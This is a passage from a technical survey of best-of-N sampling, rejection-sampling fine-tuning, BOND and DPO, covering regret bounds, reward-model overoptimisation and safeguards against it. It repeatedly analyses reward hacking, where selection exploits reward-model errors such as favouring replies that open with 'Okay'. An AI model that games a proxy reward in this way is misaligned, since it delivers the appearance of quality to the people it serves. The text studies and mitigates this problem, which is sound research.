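They compare the selected responses with those of some good target policy $\pi^*$. The shortfall in expected true reward is the regret. How small it can be depends on coverage, a measure of how well the reference model already produces the target's responses:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right], \qquad C_\infty = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

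A lower number means better coverage. If the target policy picks at random from the best tenth of the reference model's responses, each of those becomes ten times as likely, and both numbers are 10. The two numbers can also differ widely. If the target behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one of a few responses that together make up a millionth of the reference model's output, the average $C$ is about 2, but the maximum $C_\infty$ is about 1,000.

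Since best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, the mean squared error on selected responses is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the mean absolute error at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that limit reaches the whole range at N = 100, so the guarantee is empty from there on. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove

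$$\text{regret of best-of-}N \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is the regret from drawing too few candidates to find a good response, and the second is the regret from exploiting the reward model's errors. The best N balances the two and gives a regret of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and that another method reaches this limit. For a given $C$, making $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller cuts the lowest achievable regret a thousandfold, but it cuts best-of-N's regret only a hundredfold. They construct cases in which best-of-N does this badly, so the gap is not due to a loose proof.

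The gap closes if the maximum ratio $C_\infty$ is also small. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N then has a regret of about $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Sriraman and Block's case for it

Sriraman and Block, whose paper appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, replace squared error with the rate of pairwise disagreement described earlier. In symbols, let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if reward $r$ ranks $y$ above $y'$, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error is

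$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\,|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y')-\phi_{r^*}(y,y')|\,\big]$$

Success is the win rate against the reference model under the true ranking, and regret is the shortfall in that win rate. They also use a more flexible measure of coverage:

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\max\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-M,\;0\right)\right]$$

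This is the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the reference model's. In the example with the rare responses, $\mathcal{E}_{100}$ is only about 0.0009, even though the maximum ratio is very large, because those responses make up just a thousandth of the target's output.

Leaving out constants and logarithms again, Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_N$. They also prove that no method that samples from the reference model and scores the samples can guarantee a regret below the minimum of this expression over N. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N reaches that minimum up to a logarithmic factor.

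### Why both results hold

The two theorems make different assumptions about the reward model, and neither kind of error bounds the other. Squared error depends on the scale of the scores, so it can be huge while the pairwise error is zero. Sriraman and Block show that the pairwise error can stay above 6% while the squared error is almost zero. This happens when half the responses are equally excellent and the other half differ from one another only slightly, because tiny random errors in the scores scramble the order of the second half.

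The theorems also favour different behaviour. Suppose ordinary responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and a few extremely rare responses have a true reward of 1. Policy A always gives an ordinary response with a reward of 0.09. Policy B gives a random ordinary response 90% of the time and one of the rare responses 10% of the time.

| | Expected reward | Win rate against the reference model |
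|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.09 | 90% |
| Policy B | 0.145 | 55% |

Policy B has the higher expected reward, but policy A has the higher win rate. Huang and colleagues show best-of-N failing in cases that depend on large reward differences among responses the reference model rarely generates. According to Sriraman and Block, such differences have little effect on win rate.

The measures agree when every response is either right or wrong. If a share $p$ of the reference model's responses is correct and a policy is correct with probability $q$, the policy's win rate is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(q-p)$, so maximising $q$ also maximises the win rate. The two coverage numbers are also equal. A target policy that gives only correct responses, each $1/p$ times as likely as under the reference model, has $C = C_\infty = 1/p$. Huang and colleagues accept that best-of-N should be close to optimal in this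 case.

Sriraman and Block suggest that the weakness Huang and colleagues found comes from the assumptions in that earlier work, not from a fundamental limit of best-of-N. This seems right for a developer who cares about winning comparisons, but not for one who worries about rare disasters, because a win rate counts a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one equally. Sriraman and Block's guarantee also requires a very accurate reward model. If the model misorders one pair in four, the term $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ reaches 1 at four candidates, and the guarantee is then uninformative because no win rate can fall short by more than 1.

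The two papers agree that N must be large enough to find good responses and small enough to limit exploitation, and that their theorems don't determine the best N for a particular prompt. The following safeguards either use data to find a good setting or limit the effect of extra candidates. Each has a parameter for how strongly to trust the reward model, and choosing it well requires some measure of true quality.

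### Tuning N or the softness of selection

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected true quality of best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a developer who finds the peak doesn't have to check larger values of N for a higher one.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, locates the turning point from a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a measure of true quality:

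1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile $u$ among the reference model's responses, from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate the true quality $q(u)$ at each percentile.
3. Find the N at which a small increase would no longer change the expected quality of the winner. This is the solution of $\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$.
4. Round N to a whole number.

For example, let $q(u) = u - u^{100}$. Quality rises with the proxy score up to about the 95th percentile and then falls to zero at the very top. Since the average of $u^k$ under best-of-N is $N/(N+k)$, the winner's expected quality is

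$$\frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{N+100}$$

It is 0.49 for a single sample, peaks at 0.82 for N = 10, then falls back to 0.49 for N = 100 and to 0.16 for N = 512. Although the reward model ranks most pairs of responses correctly, a developer who drew 100 candidates would gain nothing over drawing one.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the candidate's score percentile as a fraction from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate has the same chance, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With $\lambda = 10$, a candidate at the 100th percentile is about 150 times as likely to be picked as one at the median. The best $\lambda$ is the one at which true quality and percentile are uncorrelated among the selected responses, so favouring high scores more strongly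 would not improve quality further.

A third option, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and adds one. Its output distribution is very close to the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective with the percentile as the reward. For the same expected reward, their KL divergences from the reference model differ by at most 0.007.

Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except at the top of the ranking, where they made it fall as the proxy rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 candidates. In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on the judgments of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs.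 Tuning $\lambda$ again avoided the fall in true reward. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores it.

HedgeTune's main weakness is that it needs true-quality scores. A developer might get these from a stronger reward model or an AI judge that is too expensive to run on every candidate, but if that scorer shares the proxy's biases, the estimated peak will be wrong. Using a single setting for all prompts can also be too cautious for some and too aggressive for others.

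### Limiting how much likelier a response can become

Ordinary best-of-N uses one number for two purposes. A larger N gives a better search, and it also makes selection stricter. InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by

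$$w(y) = \max\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\;0\right)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier rises linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty.

Suppose that four candidates score 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the maximum possible score is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

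1. It finds the cut-off at which the multipliers average 1. Here $\lambda = 0.4$, and the multipliers are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.
2. It computes the largest multiplier that any response could have, $(1-0.4)/0.2 = 3$.
3. It draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by 3. A response scoring 0.8 has a 67% chance and one scoring 0.5 a 17% chance.
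4. It returns the first accepted response, or one final sample if it accepts none of the N it draws.

If the four candidates represent equal shares of the reference model's output, the user gets the top one half the time. Drawing thousands more would make the cut-off more accurate, but no response could become more than about three times as likely. This cap is why the method's guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The guarantee matches the theoretical limit only if $\beta$ suits the coverage and the reward model's error, which are both usually unknown.

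Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N at 8,192 candidates, using Microsoft's small language model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and three sets of questions with checkable answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model, OASST, lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With two stronger reward models, both methods gained 12–13%, and best-of-N was slightly ahead. InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. The experiments are therefore better evidence that it prevents a collapse in accuracy than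 that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The answers were also marked only right or wrong, and the theory predicts little difference between the methods in that case.

Sriraman and Block's regularised variant is easier to implement. The developer draws N candidates, ranks them, and returns one at random from the top $N/M$, rounded up. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, the developer picks at random from the top 100. M sets how strict the selection is, and a larger N only gives a more accurate estimate of the top sixteenth.

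In the earlier example, where the reward model ranks the 5% of replies that open with "Okay" above all others, best-of-64 raises their share to 96%. With M = 4, the variant returns a random reply from the top quarter. The "Okay" replies make up a fifth of that quarter, so their share stays at about 20% for any large N. The variant still returns these replies too often, but drawing more candidates no longer makes the error worse.

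Sriraman and Block prove that the variant's win-rate regret is at most about $\mathcal{E}_M + M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + 1/N$, so with a suitable M it matches tuned best-of-N. They also show that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse by this measure. They report no experiments, and they expect best-of-N to remain the main choice where a developer doesn't need performance to hold up as N grows. Choosing M is no easier than choosing N, but a developer who has found a good M can draw more candidates without having to choose M again.

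### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Both limits use only a response's score and how often the reference model produces it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this is too conservative, because some unusual responses really are better. Their method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model and lowers its score accordingly.

The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning, in which an agent gets extra reward for reaching states where a small network predicts badly, since poor predictions suggest that the state is new. Caution treats poor predictions as a warning. The developer freezes the reward model and takes the activations $T(x,y)$ at one of its intermediate layers. A second, smaller network $P(x,y)$ learns to predict those activations on ordinary responses from the language model. It needs prompts but no human labels.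 When selecting a response, the developer computes

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

and returns the candidate with the highest result. The prediction error should be small for responses like those in training and larger for strange ones. Computing it costs about as much as the original score.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model, OASST as the reward model and up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K training problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

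| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination gives the best results and nearly eliminates the decline. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy, but both are calculated from caution's peak. At N = 512, the improvement is 9.6 percentage points.

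On the other two sets the penalty works better without the reward model. The penalty contains no information about whether an answer is correct and only favours responses that resemble ordinary ones. Adding the reward model's scores to it lowers accuracy at N = 512 from 22.1% to 11.0%, so those scores were misleading. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model, OASST, scores responses on superficial signs of quality when problems are much harder than those it was trained on. The BigBench-Hard result is therefore mainly a warning about using that reward model outside its range. A developer who saw this pattern in a test should replace the reward model or stop using it for those prompts, because the penalty recovers only part of the loss.

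Even on GSM8K, the penalty contributes more to accuracy than the reward model does. In a separate test that varied the weight on each, final accuracy was highest, at 81.0%, with 80% of the weight on the penalty, compared with 79.8% for the penalty alone and 71.2% for the reward model alone. The choice of features also matters. When the predictor learned to match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's own activations, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful predictor was also slightly worse, apparently because it learned to predict even unusual responses.

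Some of the gains may come from selecting responses that follow the required answer format, which is useful on these benchmarks but would matter less for open-ended writing. In one example, the reward model scored a long, wrong solution that didn't follow the format highest out of 1,000 responses to a word problem about laundry. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th place to first.

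OASST was a reasonable choice, since it did better on GSM8K than two newer reward models of similar size. But with stronger reward models, there is less damage for a safeguard to prevent. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary best-of-N with OASST made Phi-3-Mini worse at GSM8K, while the other three reward models still improved it at 8,192 candidates.

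## Fine-tuning the model on the responses selected

Best-of-N generates N candidates for every answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) generates the candidates during training instead, so the finished model needs only one sample per answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RFT as among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and cites Llama 2 as an early example of its use.

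### The procedure

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, set out a standard version called reward-ranked fine-tuning:

1. Sample N candidates from the current model for each prompt in a batch.
2. Score every candidate with the reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and discard the others.
4. Fine-tune the model on the responses kept.
5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model until the reward stops rising.

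Step 4 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning by maximum likelihood. Writing $\pi_N$ for the best-of-N distribution, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_N}\big[\log\pi(y)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi) + \text{a constant}$$

The loss is minimised at $\pi=\pi_N$, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would match best-of-N with a single sample. The loss uses neither the scores nor the discarded candidates.

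Sampling, scoring and training are separate stages, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, whereas PPO usually needs four. The developer can also read the selected responses before training on them, which Dong and colleagues think helps against reward hacking. For example, the developer would easily notice if most replies in a batch opened with "Okay".

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with 2,048 prompts per round and 32 candidates per prompt. The average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for their main PPO run. Human raters preferred the RAFT model's response on 66 of 100 prompts and the PPO model's on 14. Against a PPO run with a weaker KL penalty, RAFT led by only 44 to 32. The comparison wasn't on equal terms, because the PPO runs trained only a small set of added weights to save memory, while RAFT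 updated the whole model.

### Which responses to keep

Step 3 keeps one response per prompt. A developer could instead pool all the candidates and keep the highest scores overall. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four candidates each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four candidates | Top per prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
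| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Pooling raises the average score of the training data from 0.76 to 0.78, but it uses prompt 3 twice and drops prompt 5. Pooling is hard to justify with a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scores aren't comparable across prompts. If the model scored every response to prompt 5 higher by 0.3, prompt 5 would supply two of the top five responses and prompt 1 none.

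Verifier scores are comparable across prompts, but keeping every correct response fills the data with easy questions. With eight attempts per question, one that the model always gets right contributes eight examples, while one that it rarely gets right contributes one or none. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about weather data, therefore keeps at most two correct responses per question. It ranks them by fewest execution errors, then fewest turns, then least text.

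*SlimSearcher* (2026) applies a stricter rule to web-search agents. It runs the agent on each question four times and drops the questions that the agent always or never answers correctly. A question with a 50% success rate is kept 87.5% of the time, and one with a 95% success rate 18.5% of the time. Among the correct attempts at each remaining question, it keeps the one that used the fewest tool calls and tokens, as measured by a weighted score, so that the agent learns to search efficiently as well as answer correctly.

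### The number of candidates and the temperature

Dong and colleagues found that using more candidates raised the final reward, though with diminishing returns, from 2.18 with 8 candidates to 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Training time increased modestly, from 5 hours with 8 candidates to about 7 with 32 in a timing test, because larger batches of candidates needed fewer rounds.

Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 with 8 candidates lowered the final reward from 2.20 to 2.14 but made the trained model's text more varied. Using 32 candidates at the higher temperature raised the reward to 2.29 and gave the most varied text. Dong and colleagues recommend using the highest temperature that still produces sensible text, with more candidates to make up for the lower average quality.

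The right amount of variety also depends on how people will use the model. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on its own solutions to programming problems. Training on solutions sampled for variety, rather than on four independent samples per problem, lowered the success rate on a single attempt from 21.5% to 19.5% but raised the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts from 34.9% to 38.7%. These runs used all the sampled solutions, right or wrong, so the difference came from the sampling, not from filtering.

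### Why repeated selection compounds

Let $u$ again be a response's score percentile among the reference model's responses. In the first round, the best of N candidates falls below $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$. Suppose that fine-tuning reproduces this distribution exactly. The second round then draws N candidates from the new model, and the best of those falls below $u$ with probability

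$$\big(u^N\big)^N = u^{N^2}$$

Two rounds of best-of-N are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-$N^2$. Sessa and colleagues use the general version, in which M rounds are equivalent to best-of-$N^M$.

The table shows the results of three perfect rounds of best-of-4. The last column uses the earlier example of a reward model that ranks every reply opening with "Okay" above all others, where 5% of the original replies open that way.

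| Rounds | Candidates drawn per prompt | Equivalent to | Proxy win rate against the original | "Okay" replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | one sample | 50.0% | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | best-of-4 | 80.0% | 19% |
| 2 | 8 | best-of-16 | 94.1% | 56% |
| 3 | 12 | best-of-64 | 98.5% | 96% |

Sampling 12 candidates now works as well as sampling 64 did before, but best-of-N's cap no longer provides protection. If one reply in a thousand opened with "Okay", one round of best-of-64 could raise the share to 6%, and a second could raise it to 98%.

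A second round can also undo the gain from the first. In the earlier example, where true quality rises with the proxy score and then collapses at the very top, best-of-10 raised expected quality from 0.49 to 0.82. A second round of best-of-10 is equivalent to best-of-100, which brings quality back to 0.49, and a third would take it to 0.09. The developer has to measure true quality after every round, because a setting that was safe in the first round may be far too aggressive by the third.

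Real fine-tuning compounds much more slowly than this. With 8 candidates at a temperature of 1.0, the best-of-8 responses from Dong and colleagues' starting model had an average reward of 2.48. Their runs with 8 candidates took 15–18 rounds to converge, and the trained model averaged 2.14 on held-out prompts. Fifteen perfect rounds would have been equivalent to choosing the best of about 35 trillion candidates, yet the trained model scored below the 2.48 expected from one perfect round. Each round trained on only 2,048 responses, and a model that imitates a few thousand examples won't reproduce the whole distribution they came from.

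When a verifier selects the responses, gains compound across rounds because later rounds reach new prompts. If the first round worked perfectly, the model would always answer the prompts it covered correctly, and further selection on those prompts would change nothing. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, four attempts have about a 4% chance of producing a training example. If training on other problems raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to about 34%.

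### Where each round starts

Compounding depends on which model generates the candidates. If every round samples from the original model, the target stays at best-of-N. The choice of starting weights for fine-tuning is separate. RAFT uses the current model for both, so any damage from one round carries into the next. ReST-EM, a self-training method from 2023, samples from the latest model but restarts fine-tuning from the original weights each time. Its predecessor, ReST, samples less often by fine-tuning several times on one batch while raising the score a response needs to stay in the data.

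*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) also separates the two choices. It draws four candidates per question from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, filters them, and trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the roughly one million that remain. Restarting should remove side effects of the earlier training, but it can't remove any that show up in the selected responses.

Developers can also slow the drift with a KL penalty. RAFT does this by subtracting $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each score before ranking. Dong and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03, with little effect on fluency or variety.

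*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-N without a penalty converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this setting, that policy gives only the highest-scoring responses. Mixing the reference model back in after every round leads to a less extreme policy that balances winning against staying close to the reference.

### BOND and the choice of divergence

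Sessa and colleagues' BOND (2024) has the same target as RFT, the best-of-N distribution, but trains the policy towards it differently. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\|\pi)$, which averages over the target's responses, whereas the backward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_N)$, averages over the policy's own. Both are zero when the policy matches the target exactly, but minimising them gives different approximations when it can't.

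Suppose the target gives two good responses, A and B, almost equally often, and a bad one, C, 0.1% of the time. The model can represent only the two policies in the table.

| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Narrow | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Forward KL is lower for the policy that covers both good responses, even though it gives the bad one half the time, while backward KL is lower for the policy that nearly always gives a good response but almost never gives B. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence.

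The forward part needs only fine-tuning on selected responses. For the backward part, the policy samples a response and receives the rank reward $\ln F$. BOND estimates $F$ by drawing responses from the reference model (16 in the early experiments) and counting how many score no higher than the policy's response.

This estimate becomes unreliable as N grows, because the target depends on $F^{N-1}$. For a response at the 90th percentile, an estimate from 16 samples has a standard error of about 0.075. Overestimating $F$ by that much makes the response look 1.3 times too likely at N = 4, but 155 times too likely at N = 64.

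BOND avoids large N by compounding small steps. It distils best-of-2 or best-of-4 of an anchor model, which begins as the reference model and then follows the policy. The practical version, J-BOND, draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor for each prompt. It then makes three updates:

1. It fine-tunes the policy on the better of the two anchor responses.
2. It gives the policy's own response a reward of $-\ln 16$, about −2.77, if that response scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.
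3. It moves the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy's, 2% in the main experiments.

The number 16 makes this crude reward correct on average for a median response, which loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time and so gets an average reward of −0.69, or $\ln 0.5$. The approximation is also good at the 10th percentile, where the average is −2.25 and the true value is −2.30.

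On a news summarisation task, the averaged divergence brought the policy close to the target in both forward and backward KL, while forward KL alone gave lower-ranked summaries. Runs with a fixed target levelled off, but runs with a moving anchor kept improving and had about the same reward at a given KL divergence. With Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given divergence than a simple reinforcement learning method at any of four penalty strengths. The scores all came from the reward models used in training, so they show that BOND optimises a proxy efficiently, but not that it resists reward hacking.

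### Later distillation methods

Google continued to use the approach. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage based on improved versions of BOND and of two methods that average the weights of several models. The rewards in this stage included code execution and known answers to mathematics problems as well as learned reward models.

Yang and colleagues' method, WIND, replaces the log of the win rate with the win rate itself, which is easier to estimate. WIND needs two responses per prompt in each step. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and compared WIND with their own variant of J-BOND. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, WIND rose from 7.99 after the first round to 8.20 after the third, while the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 to 7.78. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.8% to 77.2% with WIND, and started and ended at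 76.1% with the variant. The differences are small, and a variant run by a competing team is not the strongest test of J-BOND.

Other work keeps best-of-N at inference time and trains the model to generate good candidates for it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes this inference-aware fine-tuning, which applies the loss to the response that best-of-N returns rather than to a single sample. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones.

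When a verifier judges the responses, the chance that at least one of N samples succeeds rises with the single-sample success rate $p$ at a slope of $N(1-p)^{N-1}$. At N = 16, the slope is about 14 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.0005 for one it solves half the time. Nearly all of the training signal therefore comes from hard problems, where ordinary RFT has the fewest examples. The resulting model suits a service that always draws 16 candidates, but it may be worse for one that draws a single sample.

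### Rejection sampling in recent training reports

In recent open training reports, rejection sampling mostly prepares data for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins. A stronger model often generates the candidates, and a verifier usually filters them when their answers can be checked.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses both kinds of scorer. For conversation, the developers sampled several responses from another open model, GLM-5, and had a reward model pick the best. They sometimes left worse responses in the earlier turns so the model would learn to recover from a poor start, but trained only on the final response. For programs that run on graphics processors, they rejected candidates that failed to compile or gave wrong results and kept the fastest of the rest.

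For software agents, the developers kept only runs that passed a final test. They also excluded runs in which the agent edited code without ever testing it, used forbidden version-control commands or left debugging code in the finished patch, because such runs can complete the task and still be bad examples to imitate.

Its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), keeps video-analysis runs only if the answer matches a reference and the required tools worked. The same project removes all reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens, to concentrate on developed, multi-step reasoning. This filter directly favours length, a preference that developers usually try to keep out of reward models.

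Some teams apply the method later in training. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* places it between two stages of reinforcement learning and credits the scheme to DeepSeek's 2025 work. For three of its models, *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. The developers first trained on all the sampled runs, including failures, then repeated only the correct ones while lowering the learning rate at the end.

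Filters vary even more in strictness than in position. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, checked reasoning examples for accuracy in areas such as mathematics and code, but each phase of filtering typically removed no more than 1% of the data. Keeping 99% of samples corresponds to a KL divergence of only 0.01, so this is closer to data cleaning than to optimisation. *Marathoner* (2026) ran 53,000 tasks through three agent programs, all using the large open model Kimi K3, and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the 40,820 successful runs. That is about a quarter of all runs if each program attempted each task once.

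Some leading open models now use on-policy distillation instead of RFT for the last step of combining skills. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains more than ten specialist models and merges them this way, and both Nemotron reports describe a similar stage. The student model writes a response, and a specialist supplies target probabilities for each token. The student therefore gets a training signal for every token, whereas RFT either trains on a whole response or discards it.

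### Reliable scores and good candidates

RFT assumes that the scorer ranks the top candidates correctly, since only those reach the training data. Lambert suggests checking this by training one model on the top-scoring responses and another on the same number of randomly chosen ones. If the first model is no better, the scores or the candidates gave no useful basis for selection. The random set serves as a control because fine-tuning on any extra responses can change a model's accuracy.

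A verifier that checks only the final answer can accept a response that reached it through poor reasoning. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) trains a model to judge claims and explain its verdicts, and accepts any response whose verdict matches the recorded one. Where the first attempt failed, the researchers sampled up to 32 more. If poor reasoning reaches the right verdict 5% of the time, there is an 81% chance that it will do so at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking the accepted responses on how well their explanations drew on the source text. Filtering by outcome alone can also teach the model bad behaviour that the final answer doesn't reveal.

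The other assumption is that the candidates already include good responses. Extra sampling in the same experiment raised the share of training questions with an acceptable response from 86.2% to 96.5%, and the researchers dropped the remaining 253 questions. The dropped questions are likely to be among the hardest, which are the ones the model most needs training on.

Filtering discards far more responses in harder domains. *VAM* (2026) used rejection sampling as a baseline for teaching chess moves, and only 5.7% of responses from a 3-billion-parameter model matched the known solution, compared with 8.9% from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. In *Zephyrus-R1*, the acceptance rate was 31.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter one, so the weaker model had fewer accepted responses to learn from.

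Sampling from a stronger model avoids much of this problem. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, on its own selected responses, and it reached an average reward of 0.21. When they fine-tuned it on selected responses from LLaMA-7B instead, it reached 0.74. The teacher's best-of-N then limits the student's reward, and the student can move much further from its own starting point than $\ln N$ would allow.

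## Training on groups of preferred and rejected responses

Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, preference optimisation also trains on the rejected responses, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), contrasts one preferred response with one rejected response for each prompt, while group-wise methods contrast several of each.

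### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from another. The rest of the expression serves as an implicit score for any policy:

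$$u(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's output:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(u(y^+) - u(y^-)\big)$$

Training needs no reinforcement learning and no new samples from the policy. The policy starts as the reference model, so every $u$ starts at zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become twice as likely has a $u$ of 0.07.

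Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight proportional to $\sigma(u(y^-)-u(y^+))$. This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.73 if the rejected response scores one point higher, and 0.05 if the preferred response scores three points higher. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

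If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover every possible response, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Real data cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

People can label the responses, but developers now often sample several candidates, score them with a reward model, and keep the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as a pair. The scores determine which response the policy is trained to prefer, but they are not used in the loss.

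### From one pair to two groups

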